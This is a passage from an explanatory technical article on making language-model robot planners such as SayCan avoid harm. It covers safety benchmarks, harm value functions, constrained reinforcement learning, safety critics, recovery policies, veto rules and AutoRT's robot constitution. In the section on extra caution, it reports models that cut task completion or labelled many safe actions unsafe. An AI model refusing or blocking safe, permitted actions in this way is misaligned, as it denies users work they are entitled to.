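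DESPITE doesn't test systems like SayCan. Zhang and colleagues evaluated language models alone and note that systems that combine them with other planning methods may behave differently. When they added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to 50 of the tasks, the share of safe, working plans fell by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Irrelevant skills may affect SayCan less, because although it has hundreds of them for any given request, it scores each skill separately instead of putting the whole list into the prompt.

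### Recognising a hazard and planning around it

A language model that can't recognise a hazard has no reason to rank a dangerous step lower. Farag and colleagues tested recognition and planning separately. They first gave nine models 1,000 single actions, half of them safe, and asked whether each action was safe in the room described. Gemini-3-pro identified 99.2% of the unsafe actions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 96.4%.

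The same models then planned 243 longer chores, such as boiling a potato or making breakfast, in rooms with an average of 96 objects and 12 potential hazards. A program carried out each plan and recorded any hazard the plan caused along the way or left behind. When the prompt contained only ordinary examples, Gemini completed 93.4% of the chores, but only 35.8% safely. The other models completed between 10.7% and 25.9% safely.

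The wording of the prompts may explain part of the gap, since the test of single actions included a list of hazard types to consider, while the plain planning prompt had no safety instructions. The chores also gave the models many more chances to go wrong, and some of the hazards are minor, such as leaving a cabinet open. Still, the contrast matters for SayCan, which prompts the model to choose the next step but never to judge whether it is safe.

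Farag and colleagues replaced the ordinary examples in their prompts with ones in which the plan avoids hazards, and every model improved, with Gemini going from 35.8% to 58.0%. When they also added written guidelines and asked the models to review the plan for hazards, Gemini reached 78.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the next best at 63.8%. SayCan could easily adopt the first change because its prompt already includes 17 worked examples. Some of them could have shown a plan that puts a knife away instead of leaving it on the table.

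More caution had drawbacks for some models. Reviewing the plan cut GPT-5-mini's chore completion rate from 79.8% to 60.9%. In the test of single actions, Gemini labelled 22.7% of the safe actions as unsafe. A robot that refused safe actions that often would irritate its users, who might then look for ways to switch the caution off.

Farag and colleagues found the same pattern in weak models that appears in DESPITE. With ordinary examples, the small model Qwen3-4B caused no hazard in 37.45% of the chores, the same rate as Gemini, but completed only 30% of them. They point out that a model can avoid hazards by straying from the task and handling the wrong objects, so the rate of chores completed safely is the better comparison.

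### Hazards that only the camera shows

DESPITE and CAPSafe describe the room in words, but the basic version of SayCan gives its language model neither a description nor a picture. A test in *SafeMind* shows how much this information matters. It pairs one harmless instruction with two pictures, one safe and one dangerous. For example, when the instruction is "turn on the microwave", the dangerous picture shows a cat inside the microwave.

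SayCan's language model receives no picture, so its score for "turn on the microwave" would be the same in both cases, however well it understood cats and microwaves. But the seven models in *SafeMind*, which did receive the pictures, avoided the hazard in only 9.5% to 29.1% of the dangerous scenes across 750 of these pairs. Connecting SayCan's language model to the camera would thus have been necessary to catch this kind of hazard, but with models from that period it would not have been enough.

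*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) runs a similar test in a simulated home, where the robot receives new camera images after each action. Its 161 scenarios contain 388 safety risks, some of which become visible only during the task. If the task is to put an apple on a plate, the robot may see that the plate is dirty only after opening the cabinet. It has to clean the plate before using it, and wiping it afterwards counts as a violation even though the final scene looks fine.

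The prompt included a general reminder to consider hazards. GPT-4o completed 81.3% of the tasks, but only 33.8% without breaking a safety condition. Gemini-2.5-pro completed the most tasks safely, at 42.5%. Both models were much better at precautions that come after a step, such as turning the stove off, than at those that come before it, such as moving a bottle of oil away from the burner. GPT-4o took 81.5% of the precautions that come after a step and 16.7% of those that come before.

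Lu and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that a model can work out the later precautions from the text of its previous actions but needs visual information about the scene to identify the earlier ones. SayCan's language model also receives its previous steps as text. It might therefore select the skill of closing a drawer that the robot has opened, if that skill is on the list, but it would have no information about something flammable by the stove. Camera images affect SayCan's choice of skill only through the value functions, which learned to predict success. The policies also receive images, but only to carry out the chosen skill.

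None of these four benchmarks tested SayCan, so its rate of harmful choices is unknown. It would probably be lower than the benchmark rates in some respects, because most of the hazards in the benchmarks involve stoves, microwaves or liquids that SayCan's robot has no skills to use. For hazards that the robot's skills could create, the benchmark scores are more likely to overstate SayCan's safety, because its language model has less information about the room than the tested models had.

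The scores are also dated. Zhang and colleagues ran the proprietary models in November 2025, and Farag and colleagues, who published almost a year later, used models from the same period. *SafeMind* and IS-Bench used older ones. A few reasoning models lead in DESPITE, so newer models would plausibly do better, but a model's score on one benchmark doesn't carry over to another. For example, Gemini 3 Pro avoided danger in 71.6% of the plans in DESPITE, but in only 37.45% of the chores in CAPSafe when it had only ordinary examples.

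Models follow safety rules far more reliably when someone states them. When Lu and colleagues put the exact safety conditions into the prompt, GPT-4o's rate of safe completion rose from 33.8% to 67.5%, and it met 91.2% of the conditions that applied. In *SafeMind*, the models obeyed safety requirements written into the instruction between 59% and 91% of the time, but their rates for unstated hazards in the picture were all below 30%. Lu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is noticing the risk. A kitchen robot therefore needs a person or another part of the system to identify the hazard first and put it into a form the planner can use.

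## Training a value function to predict harm

The affordance score carries little information about harm because it is trained only on whether the robot succeeded, but a value function could be trained the same way on a different label. If a simulator or a human rater labeled each episode 1 when the robot broke a glass and 0 otherwise, the value function would estimate the chance of breaking a glass. Engineers would then have to decide how the robot should use this second estimate.

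### One learning rule for many predictions

Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, put this in general form. They kept the mathematics of a value function and let the designer choose four ingredients freely: a policy π, a reward r for each step, a rule γ for when to stop counting, and a final reward z. The result is a general value function:

q(s, a; π, γ, r, z) = E[r(S_t+1) + … + r(S_T) + z(S_T)]

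This is the total to expect if the robot starts in state s with movement a and then follows π until the stopping time T. The rewards need have nothing to do with the robot's task. For a single "pick up the can" policy, a designer could define several predictions:

| Prediction about the same attempt | Reward at each step | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Will the robot pick up the can? | 0 | 1 if the gripper holds the can |
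| Will it break a glass? | 0 | 1 if a glass has broken |
| How many movements will it take? | 1 | 0 |

*Horde* gives an example that is close to a harm label. It suggests defining "near an obstacle" as the probability of a high reading on the robot's bump sensor within a few seconds of random movement. The robot learned many such predictions in parallel from one stream of experience, including predictions about policies it wasn't following at the time. *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning* (2012) points out that the 2011 *Horde* experiments didn't test whether this works at scale. Still, the principle can reduce the need for new data, because a team that has recorded thousands of picks can label the same recordings a second time for breakages.

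SayCan's learning rule needs one change to predict harm. It assumes that the robot will make the best movement it has learned at every later step, which suits a controller that is learning to succeed. A prediction of harm has to be based on the movements the robot will really make. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the gripper is beside a glass. Half the time the policy sweeps low past the glass, which breaks it one time in four, and half the time it lifts over the glass, which never breaks it. The chance of a breakage from that position is 0.5 × 0.25, or 0.125. If the rule assumed the safest next movement, the estimate would be 0, which would be correct only for a robot that always lifted over the glass.

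An imitation policy moves SayCan's arm, so a harm value function for SayCan would have to learn from that policy's own attempts, including the bad ones. Some suitable recordings may already exist, since raters marked episodes as unsafe or undesirable before Ahn and colleagues excluded them from the imitation data.

### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

Engineers can also bring harm into training by subtracting a penalty from the reward. If each success earns 1 and each harm costs λ, the value of a skill is

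V = P(success) − λ · P(harm)

With a harm weight of λ = 1, a skill that succeeds 90% of the time and causes harm 30% of the time has a value of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, the same as a harmless skill that succeeds 60% of the time. The careless and clumsy ways of bringing a drink tie in this way, and changing λ only changes which skills tie. With λ = 2, the harmful skill has a value of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, the same as a harmless skill that succeeds 30% of the time.

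The penalty is defensible if λ correctly weights the harm, because the tie is then correct too. An owner who would give up one delivery to avoid one spill has no reason to prefer either skill. But the engineers have to fix λ before training, for every kind of harm and every owner. Afterwards nobody can work out the predicted harm from the 0.6, and a parent who wants a stricter robot needs a newly trained one.

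The penalty also works poorly in SayCan because SayCan multiplies each skill's value by its language score. With λ = 4, the harmful skill has a value of −0.3, which SayCan's network can't output. If it could, a better fit to the request would lower a harmful skill's rank, but only among skills with negative values.

Estimating success and harm separately avoids the tie. The harmful skill has a success estimate of 0.9 and a harm estimate of 0.3, and the harmless one has 0.6 and 0. A rule that bars any action with a harm estimate above 0.1 removes the harmful skill, and the owner can change the threshold without retraining. Someone still has to choose the threshold, but a 10% chance of breaking something is easier to discuss than how many drinks a breakage is worth.

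### Constraints and budgets for harm

The usual mathematical setting for this is the constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process is the standard model in reinforcement learning, with states, movements, rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another. The constrained version adds a cost c, such as 1 whenever the robot breaks something, and a budget d:

maximise E[Σ γ^t r_t] subject to E[Σ γ^t c_t] ≤ d

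Many algorithms solve this by turning the constraint back into a penalty, a method called Lagrangian relaxation. They train the policy on r − λc and keep adjusting λ to meet a budget the engineers choose. If the robot averages 0.3 breakages per run and the budget is 0.05, λ rises until the average comes down, and if the robot is under budget, λ falls.

The budget limits only the average. A policy that never breaks anything in nineteen kitchens and breaks something on every run in the twentieth meets a budget of 0.05. The constraint also shapes the policy only during training and does not stop a particular movement afterwards.

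### A safety critic that removes risky movements

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a separate estimate of harm and used it to remove movements as the robot worked. They call it a safety critic. It starts from a label I(s), which is 1 if the state is unsafe, such as a robot that has fallen over, and 0 otherwise. The value of a movement is

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) · γ_safe · E[Q_safe(s′, a′)]

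If the state is unsafe, the value is 1 and the episode ends. Otherwise, the value is the discounted average of the values at the next step, with the next action a′ drawn from the robot's own policy. SayCan's value functions follow the same rule, except that they don't use this average and their label marks success instead of harm.

The robot then draws a batch of candidate movements from its policy, discards those with an estimated risk above a threshold ε, and picks one of the rest in proportion to the probability the policy assigns to each. If every candidate is too risky, it takes the least risky one. These fallback movements often steadied the robot but reduced its reward for the rest of the episode.

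The critic must be trained on failures before it can predict them, so Srinivasan and colleagues train in two stages. The robot first practises an easier task where failures are tolerable, such as one in simulation, then learns the harder task with the critic already restricting its actions. If the practice data include an untrained policy's flailing, the critic rates even careful movements as dangerous, because reckless ones follow them in the recordings. They therefore trained the critic on episodes from a policy it was already restricting, and had the robot try movements with predicted risk just under the threshold to find where the boundary lies.

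Discounting makes an estimate of success more cautious, but it makes the critic's estimate of harm less cautious, because with γ_safe below 1 a harm counts for less the further ahead it lies. If γ_safe were 0.9, a certain accident 22 steps away would score just under 0.1, so a threshold of 0.1 would allow the action. This matters little if the robot can still stop when the accident gets closer, but it matters more if the robot has already lifted a pan that is too heavy for its arm.

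The researchers tested the method on three simulated tasks and compared it with training that had no critic. A walker that had to reach a goal near two lava pits fell into one about 1% of the time while learning. A four-legged robot learned to run at 0.4 metres per second after practising at 0.3, and it fell about 5% of the time, roughly a third as often as without the critic. A robot hand turning a cube dropped it least often with this method, though the unrestrained policy turned the cube better.

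Lowering the threshold ε made the walker more cautious. It took the long way around the lava when ε was 0.05 and went between the pits when ε was 0.2.

Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the learning process stays within the threshold, on four assumptions:

- The critic's estimates are exact.
- Any movement that can lead to an unsafe state does so with a probability above ε.
- The practice data cover everything the robot meets later.
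- A safe movement is always available.

They say their experiments don't rely on these assumptions, and a kitchen would violate most of them. With ε at 0.05, a movement that breaks a glass one time in fifty would violate the second. The critic's errors also matter more once it is used as a filter, because the movements that fall under the threshold include those whose risk it underestimates. Similarly, the planner tends to choose skills whose success it overestimates.

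In all three tests, the harm was also a task failure, since a robot that has fallen over can't run and a hand that has dropped the cube can't turn it. The critic therefore rarely had to distinguish harmful successes from harmless ones, which SayCan's score doesn't do.

### Handing control to a recovery policy

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) came closer to that case. In one of its simulated tasks, an arm has to lift a red block out from among others without toppling any of them. A toppled neighbour counts as a violation even if the arm could still have lifted the red block. The paper opens with the example of a robot that tips over a milk carton in a fridge. Someone then has to wipe up the milk and replace the carton before the robot can go on learning.

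The method uses a harm estimate like Srinivasan's but gives the robot two policies, a task policy that learns only to do the task and a recovery policy that learns only to lower the estimated risk. At each step the task policy proposes a movement, and if the estimated risk is above the threshold, the recovery policy takes over until the danger has passed.

The task policy learns from recorded movements, which creates a problem when the recovery policy overrides it. Suppose the task policy proposes reaching straight through a stack of blocks and the recovery policy backs the arm away. If the record shows the arm backing away, the task policy gets no information about its own proposal and may keep making it. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record the proposed movement together with what happened. Without this step, the robot rarely completed its task.

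The robot starts with a set of recorded violations, which need not come from the same task. For the navigation tests, the researchers steered the robot at the nearest obstacle. For the block task, they guided the arm towards the target and added random jolts when it got close. They supplied 20,000 recorded movements for the block task. The method still worked well with 1,000, but performance dropped sharply below that.

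The Recovery RL paper compared its method with five others that put safety into the training objective, including a fixed penalty, a Lagrangian method and Srinivasan's. All the methods with a harm estimate used the same one, so the comparison isolates how each method used it. Each method was scored by its number of successes divided by its number of violations over all of training. On six simulated tasks, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. On a physical surgical robot that had to reach a target without touching printed obstacles, it scored about 3 times higher, though with only three training runs per method.

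On the block task, the results of methods with a penalty weight depended heavily on that weight, whereas Recovery RL kept violations fairly low across a range of thresholds. The researchers tuned every method, but Recovery RL was their own. A ratio of successes to violations can also be high for a robot that avoids violations by attempting less. That is unlikely to explain the result here, because they report that Recovery RL succeeded about as often as the other methods.

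In most of the tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred, so the harm estimate had predicted the danger but the policy had failed to prevent it. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the robot could call a human supervisor when the estimate predicts danger, which would make the estimate useful even for a robot with no good way to avoid the harm itself.

### Constrained training of vision-language-action models

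Srinivasan's and Thananjeyan's robots learned small tasks from scratch. More recent work applies the same ideas to vision-language-action models, which already have general skills but need further training to use them safely. SafeVLA (2025) applies the Lagrangian approach to such a model. *VLSA* (2025) objects that this kind of training usually makes safety a soft goal, so nothing enforces a limit once the robot is moving.

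Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, use a harm value function to decide what the robot learns from each moment of its experience. They describe the method as "feasibility-aware", but the word has a different meaning there. For SayCan, an action is feasible if the robot can complete it. For Tayal and Nambi, a state is feasible if some way of continuing would keep the robot within its safety limits. The two can come apart in either direction:

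| Situation | Can the robot complete "pick up the can"? | Can it stay safe from here? |
|---|---|---|
| The can is in another room and the floor is clear | No | Yes |
| The can is within reach, with a glass beside it | Yes | Yes, if the arm can go round the glass |
| The arm is already swinging too fast to miss the glass | Often | No |

Their estimate isn't a probability either. They give each state a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus the clearance the robot should keep, so a negative margin is a violation. The value of a state is the lowest margin the robot would reach if it continued as safely as possible. Leaving discounting aside, if the safest route has margins of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, the value is 0.1. The learning target for a movement in state s is

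y = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s) + γ · min{ℓ(s), Q(s′, a′)}

where ℓ(s) is the present margin and Q(s′, a′) the estimate for the next step. Because the formula takes a minimum, a near miss early in the run stays in the estimate however well the rest goes. The margin also reflects how large a violation is, unlike a yes-or-no label.

In theory, a′ is the safest next movement, so the value describes what the best possible policy could do. In three of their five tests, Tayal and Nambi instead used the robot's own next movement, which brings the estimate closer to what the robot will do.

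The harm estimate then acts as a gate during training. When it indicates that the robot can stay safe, the model learns only from the task reward. Otherwise, the model learns only to raise the margin. To test the gate against a penalty, a comparison version subtracted the same estimate from the reward instead. On a simulated wheeled robot, the gated version reached its goal without a violation in 54% of runs, against 33% for the penalty version. The average cost per run was 6.9 with the gate and 7.8 with the penalty, so most of the benefit was in getting the task done.

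The comparison with SafeVLA covers five simulated tests. Success means reaching the goal without any violation, and cost is the average total per run, in units that differ between tests.

| Simulated test | No safety training: success, cost | SafeVLA: success, cost | ShieldVLA: success, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a simple car | 8%, 45.7 | 22%, 2.66 | 32%, 1.3 |
| Wheeled robot reaching a ball | 30%, 22.2 | 34%, 14.6 | 54%, 6.9 |
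| Household robot, navigation | 45%, 13.2 | 59%, 1.82 | 68%, 1.44 |
| Household robot, fetching | 15%, 14.1 | 34%, 8.98 | 49%, 5.5 |
| Arm reaching past a cylinder | 10%, 45.0 | 34%, 13.4 | 45%, 3.5 |

The abstract reports an average cost reduction of 57% relative to SafeVLA, but the reductions in these five tests average about 47%. The 13-percentage-point gain in success does match. ShieldVLA completed only about half of all runs safely, and it has never run on a physical robot. Nothing checks the trained model's movements while it runs.

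A robot can also be trained to avoid harm using accidents in generated video. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a world model, a network that predicts the images that would follow a given movement, and trains the robot's policy under a constraint on the safety costs in those predictions. The researchers argue that constrained learning without such a model needs too much experience and explores unsafely. The predicted costs depend on the world model's accuracy, though, and a model trained on few breakages may predict too few of them.

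### Naming harms and collecting examples

Every method so far needs someone to say what counts as harm. Ak and colleagues, whose simulated robot spilled and pushed its bowl while stirring, note that it is hard to list all possible failures beforehand in an unstructured environment. They gave the robot separate risk estimates for spilling, sliding the bowl and overturning it. When one of these risks crossed a limit, a skill trained to reduce that risk took control. If several risks were high at once, a fixed order of priority determined which skill took over.

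The advantage of this design is that handling a new kind of failure takes one new estimate and one new skill, without changing the stirring skill. But someone has to notice the failure first. The robot also encountered risky situations too rarely to learn from them, so the researchers wrote procedures that staged them.

Researchers can topple a bowl on purpose to collect training data, but they won't let a child cut herself on a knife. A value function for that harm would have to learn from a stand-in, such as a knife left within a child's reach, or from a simulator that includes children. If it learned from the stand-in, it would estimate the chance that a knife is left within reach, not the chance that a child is cut. That may be good enough, because a robot shouldn't leave a knife within a child's reach even if no one gets hurt.

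Tayal and Nambi tried to avoid labelling by hand. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored each camera image of the wheeled robot on five points, such as how close the nearest obstacle was and whether the robot was heading towards it. The researchers weighted and added the scores, then fitted a curve so that the result matched whether anything unsafe had happened in each run. This reduced the human work to one yes-or-no answer per run and a list of points.

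The labeller was weak on hard cases. On 160 selected positions of the wheeled robot, the best version scored the unsafe image as more dangerous in about 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. With the original five points, a smaller model did no better than guessing because it gave almost the same score for every point. A larger model had to compare pairs that the labeller had ranked wrongly to suggest two further points, about overlapping an obstacle and being near its edge.

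When Tayal and Nambi replaced the graded scores with a simple collision label, the arm's cost fell from 3.5 to 1.2, but its success rate also fell, from 45% to 25%. Both fell for the wheeled robot too. Tayal and Nambi suggest that without information about how close a collision is, the gate closes too early and blocks useful movements. This explanation doesn't cover every case, because on the fetching task the collision label raised both the success rate and the cost.

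### Harms too rare to show up in trials

Suppose a robot carries out a skill 3,000 times without hurting anyone. If its true chance of harm per attempt is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^3000. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p that the record leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/3000 ≈ 3/3000 = 1 in 1,000

A robot that carries out 50 skills a day could therefore still hurt someone about every 20 days. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million harm-free attempts, or nearly six years of nonstop trials at one minute each. The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble the homes where the robot will work, so operating in an office kitchen without harming anyone is weak evidence that the robot would be safe in a flat with a toddler.

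The rarity of harm also makes a harm value function hard to train. If harm occurs once in a thousand attempts, 3,000 recordings contain about three examples, and a network that always predicts 0 is almost always right. Engineers can show the network the rare examples more often, as Ahn and colleagues did to balance successes and failures, but its estimates are then too high, and correcting them against real rates takes more rare examples. Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that their estimate can find the boundary of safety only in places the robot visits, and that where unsafe events are very rare, someone in effect sets the threshold by hand.

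Simulation makes millions of attempts practical, since SayCan's 3,000 processors could complete three million episodes by running a thousand each. But the resulting bound applies only to accidents in the simulator, and only to the kinds that someone has programmed it to produce.

A single 5% threshold on the probability of "any harm" would apply equally to a scald and to spilled water. Each serious harm therefore needs its own estimate and threshold, but serious harms tend to have the fewest training examples.

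### Penalties that need no list of harms

Some researchers have tried to avoid listing harms by penalising side effects in general. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2020) call their version attainable utility preservation. The robot gets a set of extra goals that have nothing to do with its task, each with a value function Q_i. For every movement, the method compares how well the robot could pursue those goals afterwards with how well it could have pursued them had it done nothing. Up to a scaling factor, the reward becomes

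R′(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing)|

Suppose one extra goal is picking up the glass, and the robot could do that 80% of the time if it first stayed still. If it knocks the glass to the floor on the way to the can, its chance of success falls to 0, and the difference of 0.8 counts against the movement. This penalty applies without anyone having to list broken glass as a harm. It also applies when the robot's abilities increase, because the aim is to discourage large changes of any kind.

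SayCan already computes a value for each "pick up" skill before every step, so a planner could in principle look for actions that would make many of those values drop. This would detect a broken glass but not a knife put down beside a child, because the robot can pick the knife up again just as easily with the child there. It would also miss a coffee stain on the carpet, which wouldn't affect any of the robot's skills. The method protects what the robot can do, which only partly overlaps with what people care about.

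Attainable utility preservation also puts its penalty inside a single reward, so a harmful skill and a clumsy one can again get the same score, depending on the weight λ. Turner and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares and can, for example, push a box into a corner where it gets stuck. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried it in SafeLife, a larger game with patterns of living cells that an agent can disturb. One randomly generated extra goal was enough to reduce the disturbance while the agent still completed its tasks. Neither study used a robot arm or a kitchen, where nearly every useful action, including opening a drawer, changes what the robot can do next.

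## Adding a separate safety check to the choice of action

A harm estimate or safety rule can prevent harm only if the planner uses it to choose actions. SayCan chooses actions by multiplying two scores, and its formula includes neither. Some later planners multiply in a safety score as a third factor. In others, a safety check can rule out an action no matter how high its other scores are.

### A safety factor for every word

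Huang, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Grounded Decoding*, kept SayCan's idea of multiplying a language probability by a score for the physical situation. Six of the eleven researchers had also worked on SayCan. Their language model doesn't rank a list of skill labels. It writes the robot's next command one word at a time (strictly, one token, which may be only part of a word), and the planner adjusts the probability of each candidate word before choosing:

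p(w_1 … w_N | s, ℓ) ∝ Π_n p_LLM(w_n | w_1 … w_n−1, ℓ) · p_G(w_1 … w_n | s)

Here ℓ is the user's request, s is the state of the robot and its surroundings, and w_n is the nth word. The factor p_LLM is the language model's probability for that word, given the request and the words so far. The factor p_G is the grounding score, which rates the command so far against the state. It is itself a product:

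p_G = p_affordance · p_safety · p_preference

Huang and colleagues include only the factors that a task needs. In their simulated tabletop tests, the robot's controller rates each point in the camera image as a place to pick something up or put it down, and the affordance factor is the controller's highest rating for the command so far.

Writing a command word by word takes much less computation than scoring every label. In a comparison of the two methods, SayCan processed about 114 times as many tokens as the simplest version of Grounded Decoding, which always picks the best next word. SayCan also succeeded more often, 64% of the time against 50%. Beam search, which keeps several partial commands in play, raised Grounded Decoding's success rate to 60% but used about four times as many tokens as the simplest version.

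The safety factor is a rule about words:

p_safety = ε/Z if the command contains "red" or "knife", and 1/Z otherwise

ε is close to zero, and Z is a scaling constant that cancels out when the planner compares candidates. In these tests, knives and red boxes represented hazards. Suppose the command so far is "pick up the", and the language model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "knife" and 0.3 to "apple". If the robot can grip both and ε is 0.001, the knife scores 0.0006 and the apple 0.3, so the robot picks up the apple.

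The preference factor has the same form but less extreme values, 0.5 if the command names one of two objects the user likes and 0.1 otherwise. The language model's probabilities can outweigh a preference if another object is rated more than five times as likely, but outweighing the safety factor would take a ratio of about 1/ε.

Although the formula makes the safety factor depend on the state s, this rule uses only the command, so a knife gets the same score in an empty room as beside a child. The rule would also penalise "pick up the red apple", and it would miss a knife if the language model wrote "blade". SayCan's fixed list would avoid that last problem, since a programmer can check every label beforehand. Huang and colleagues say such rules suit hard constraints and cases with little data, and that any function that can score a command for safety could replace them.

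They used the safety factor in three of their 20 tabletop tasks, with 20 runs of each:

| Task | Factors in the grounding score | Language model alone | Best next word | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pack the objects into the brown box | Affordance, safety | 5% | 100% | 90% |
| Pack the objects into the boxes | Affordance, safety | 5% | 75% | 70% |
| Pack a picnic box | Affordance, safety, preference | 20% | 100% | 95% |

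These large gains don't show how much the safety factor contributed, because the language model alone also lacked the affordance factor and no version left out only safety. The rule also named exactly the hazards that the test checked for. The safety factor wasn't tested on a real robot. The kitchen tests used SayCan's robot platform and skills, but their new grounding came from an object detector.

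### Multiplying and vetoing

A safety score between 0 and 1 behaves very differently from one near zero. Take a risky proposal that fits the request well and a safe one that fits it poorly, with invented scores:

| Proposal | Language score | Affordance score | Safety score | Product | With a veto on safety scores below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.18 | Removed |
| Safe | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.10 | Chosen |

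The risky proposal has the higher product even though its safety score is a fifth of the other's. A veto removes the risky proposal before the products are compared. If SayCan multiplied in a safety score this way, the robot wouldn't choose to stop either, because "done" can never score above 0.1.

If the safety score is the chance of causing no harm and the three factors are independent, their product is the chance that a step is the right one, succeeds and hurts nobody. That chance is 0.18 for the risky step and 0.10 for the safe one, so the planner chooses the risky step. Like SayCan's own formula, the product counts harmful and useless outcomes both as 0, although the risky step causes harm four times in five and the safe one usually just wastes a minute.

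The risky step loses only if its safety score falls below the ratio of the two remaining products, here 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. If the robot had another safe skill with a language score of 0.3, the risky step would lose even with a safety score of 0.2. The same danger can therefore be accepted or rejected depending on the robot's other skills, whereas a veto with a fixed threshold gives the same result each time.

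Multiplying by a safety score near zero (ε), as Huang and colleagues do, works almost like a veto, except when every alternative is very unlikely. With ε at 0.001, a hazardous word with a language probability of 0.9 scores 0.0009 and beats a safe word that scores 0.0005. They kept ε above zero to stop the combined probability collapsing to 0, which also means that the planner always has something to choose. A true veto can rule out every option, so its designer has to decide what the robot does then, such as stopping or asking a person.

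Their formula also applies the safety factor again at every word after the hazardous one, so a milder score would compound in beam search. If "knife" were the third word from the end, a factor of 0.2 would be applied three times and become 0.008. The penalty would depend on the word's position in the sentence, which is unrelated to danger.

A veto can allow one action and reject another even if their estimated risks differ by less than the estimate's error. If it checks one step at a time, it can also miss risk that builds up over a plan. Ten steps that each have a 5% chance of harm would all pass a 10% limit, but if the risks are independent, the chance of harm somewhere in the plan is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The planner could catch this by multiplying the steps' safety scores and applying the veto to the product.

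False alarms also matter more under a veto. If the safety score is multiplied by the other scores, the robot may still choose a harmless action with a wrongly low safety score when nothing else fits the request, whereas a veto rules that action out. The share of harmless actions that a check blocks therefore matters nearly as much as the share of dangerous actions it blocks.

### Collision forecasts as advice

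In *Safe Planner*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained a network to predict collisions and gave its predictions to a general-purpose vision-language model, which chose the next skill. They neither multiplied the predictions into a score nor used them as a veto.

The training data came from a simulator. The robot tried each of its skills on various objects in randomly arranged scenes, and the label for an attempt was a count:

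Risk(i, o) = collisions between the robot and objects other than o + collisions among the objects

where i is the skill and o the object it is meant to move. This is a harm value function of the kind described in the last section, except that it predicts a number of collisions instead of a probability. It reads images of the scene, including five views of the object.

Before each step, the network predicts the risk of using each skill on each object. Li and colleagues expected the planner, GPT-4V, to have trouble interpreting the raw numbers, so they turned them into a ranking in words, such as "The safest operator is to pick the bowl." The planner weighs the ranking along with the task and the camera images.

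The ranking doesn't show how risky each skill is, so one is still ranked the safest even when every available skill is likely to knock something over. GPT-4V can also ignore the ranking, so the system can't block any action.

Li and colleagues tested it on a simulated mobile robot that moved household objects in three settings, with about three objects nearby in the easy version and at least five in the hard one. Their SayCan comparison ran on GPT-4 instead of PaLM. Each figure is an average over 100 runs:

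| Setting | Collisions: SayCan | Collisions: Safe Planner | Success: SayCan | Success: Safe Planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, easy | 3.40 | 2.44 | 43% | 70% |
| Table, hard | 6.03 | 4.33 | 67% | 73% |
| Counter, easy | 3.08 | 2.07 | 29% | 40% |
| Counter, hard | 3.53 | 1.73 | 37% | 40% |
| Chair, easy | 2.28 | 1.26 | 90% | 90% |
| Chair, hard | 10.50 | 6.21 | 81% | 82% |

Collisions fell by between 28% and 51%, but the robot still averaged about three per run. The collision forecasts seem to account for nearly all of the drop, since the same planner without them averaged 4.7 collisions across the six settings, almost the same as SayCan's 4.8.

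The planner succeeded in 67.5% of runs without the forecasts and 65.8% with them, compared with 57.8% for SayCan, so the forecasts don't explain the improvement. Li and colleagues credit the gain over SayCan to their more structured way of describing skills. They attribute the small loss from adding forecasts to longer plans, since moving obstacles out of the way adds steps that can fail. Those extra steps are the nearest equivalent this system has to a rate of blocked harmless actions.

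They also tested the system on a real arm, with ten runs at each level of clutter. They scored one point for each unrelated object the robot shifted and two for each one it toppled. With three or five objects, the arm completed every task with or without the forecasts, but the forecasts cut the average damage score from 2.0 to 0.2 with three objects and from 4.2 to 1.0 with five. In one task, the robot had to fetch a strawberry box from under a tomato can. It got the same success label with and without the forecasts, but without them it knocked into two cans as it pulled the box out, and with them it moved the tomato can first.

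With seven objects, the arm succeeded in 70% of runs with the forecasts and in none without them. In clutter that dense, careless movements make the arm fail at the task itself, so careful movement serves both safety and task success.

GPT-4 and GPT-4V are several generations old, and a current model might notice on its own that a can is sitting on the box. The results are therefore better evidence that a planner can use a collision forecast than that it needs one. The designers also had to foresee the type of harm. Hitting a glass adds as much to a collision count as hitting a plastic bottle, and gently setting down a knife near a child adds nothing.

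### Google's robot constitution

A short list of written rules can cover more kinds of harm than a collision count. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024), which shares its first author and several others with SayCan, used such a list to control a fleet of Google robots that collected training data in four office buildings. The robots made about 77,000 attempts at tasks over seven months, and one person usually supervised three to five robots.

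AutoRT's robots don't need instructions from a user, though a user can set a theme such as gardening tasks. A vision-language model describes what the robot's camera shows, and a language model proposes tasks from the description. The language model then reviews each proposal with a second prompt and either assigns it to one of three controllers (a scripted pick, a learned policy or a human operator) or rejects it with a reason. The robot attempts one of the accepted tasks. No other score can reverse a rejection.

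Both prompts include what the researchers call a robot constitution:

| Type of rule | What the rules say, in summary |
|---|---|
| Foundational | Don't injure a human. Protect yourself unless that conflicts with the first rule. Obey human orders unless they conflict with either. |
| Safety | Don't attempt tasks involving humans, animals or other living things. Don't handle sharp objects. Don't handle electrical objects. |
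| Embodiment | Don't lift anything heavier than a book. Don't attempt tasks that need two arms. |

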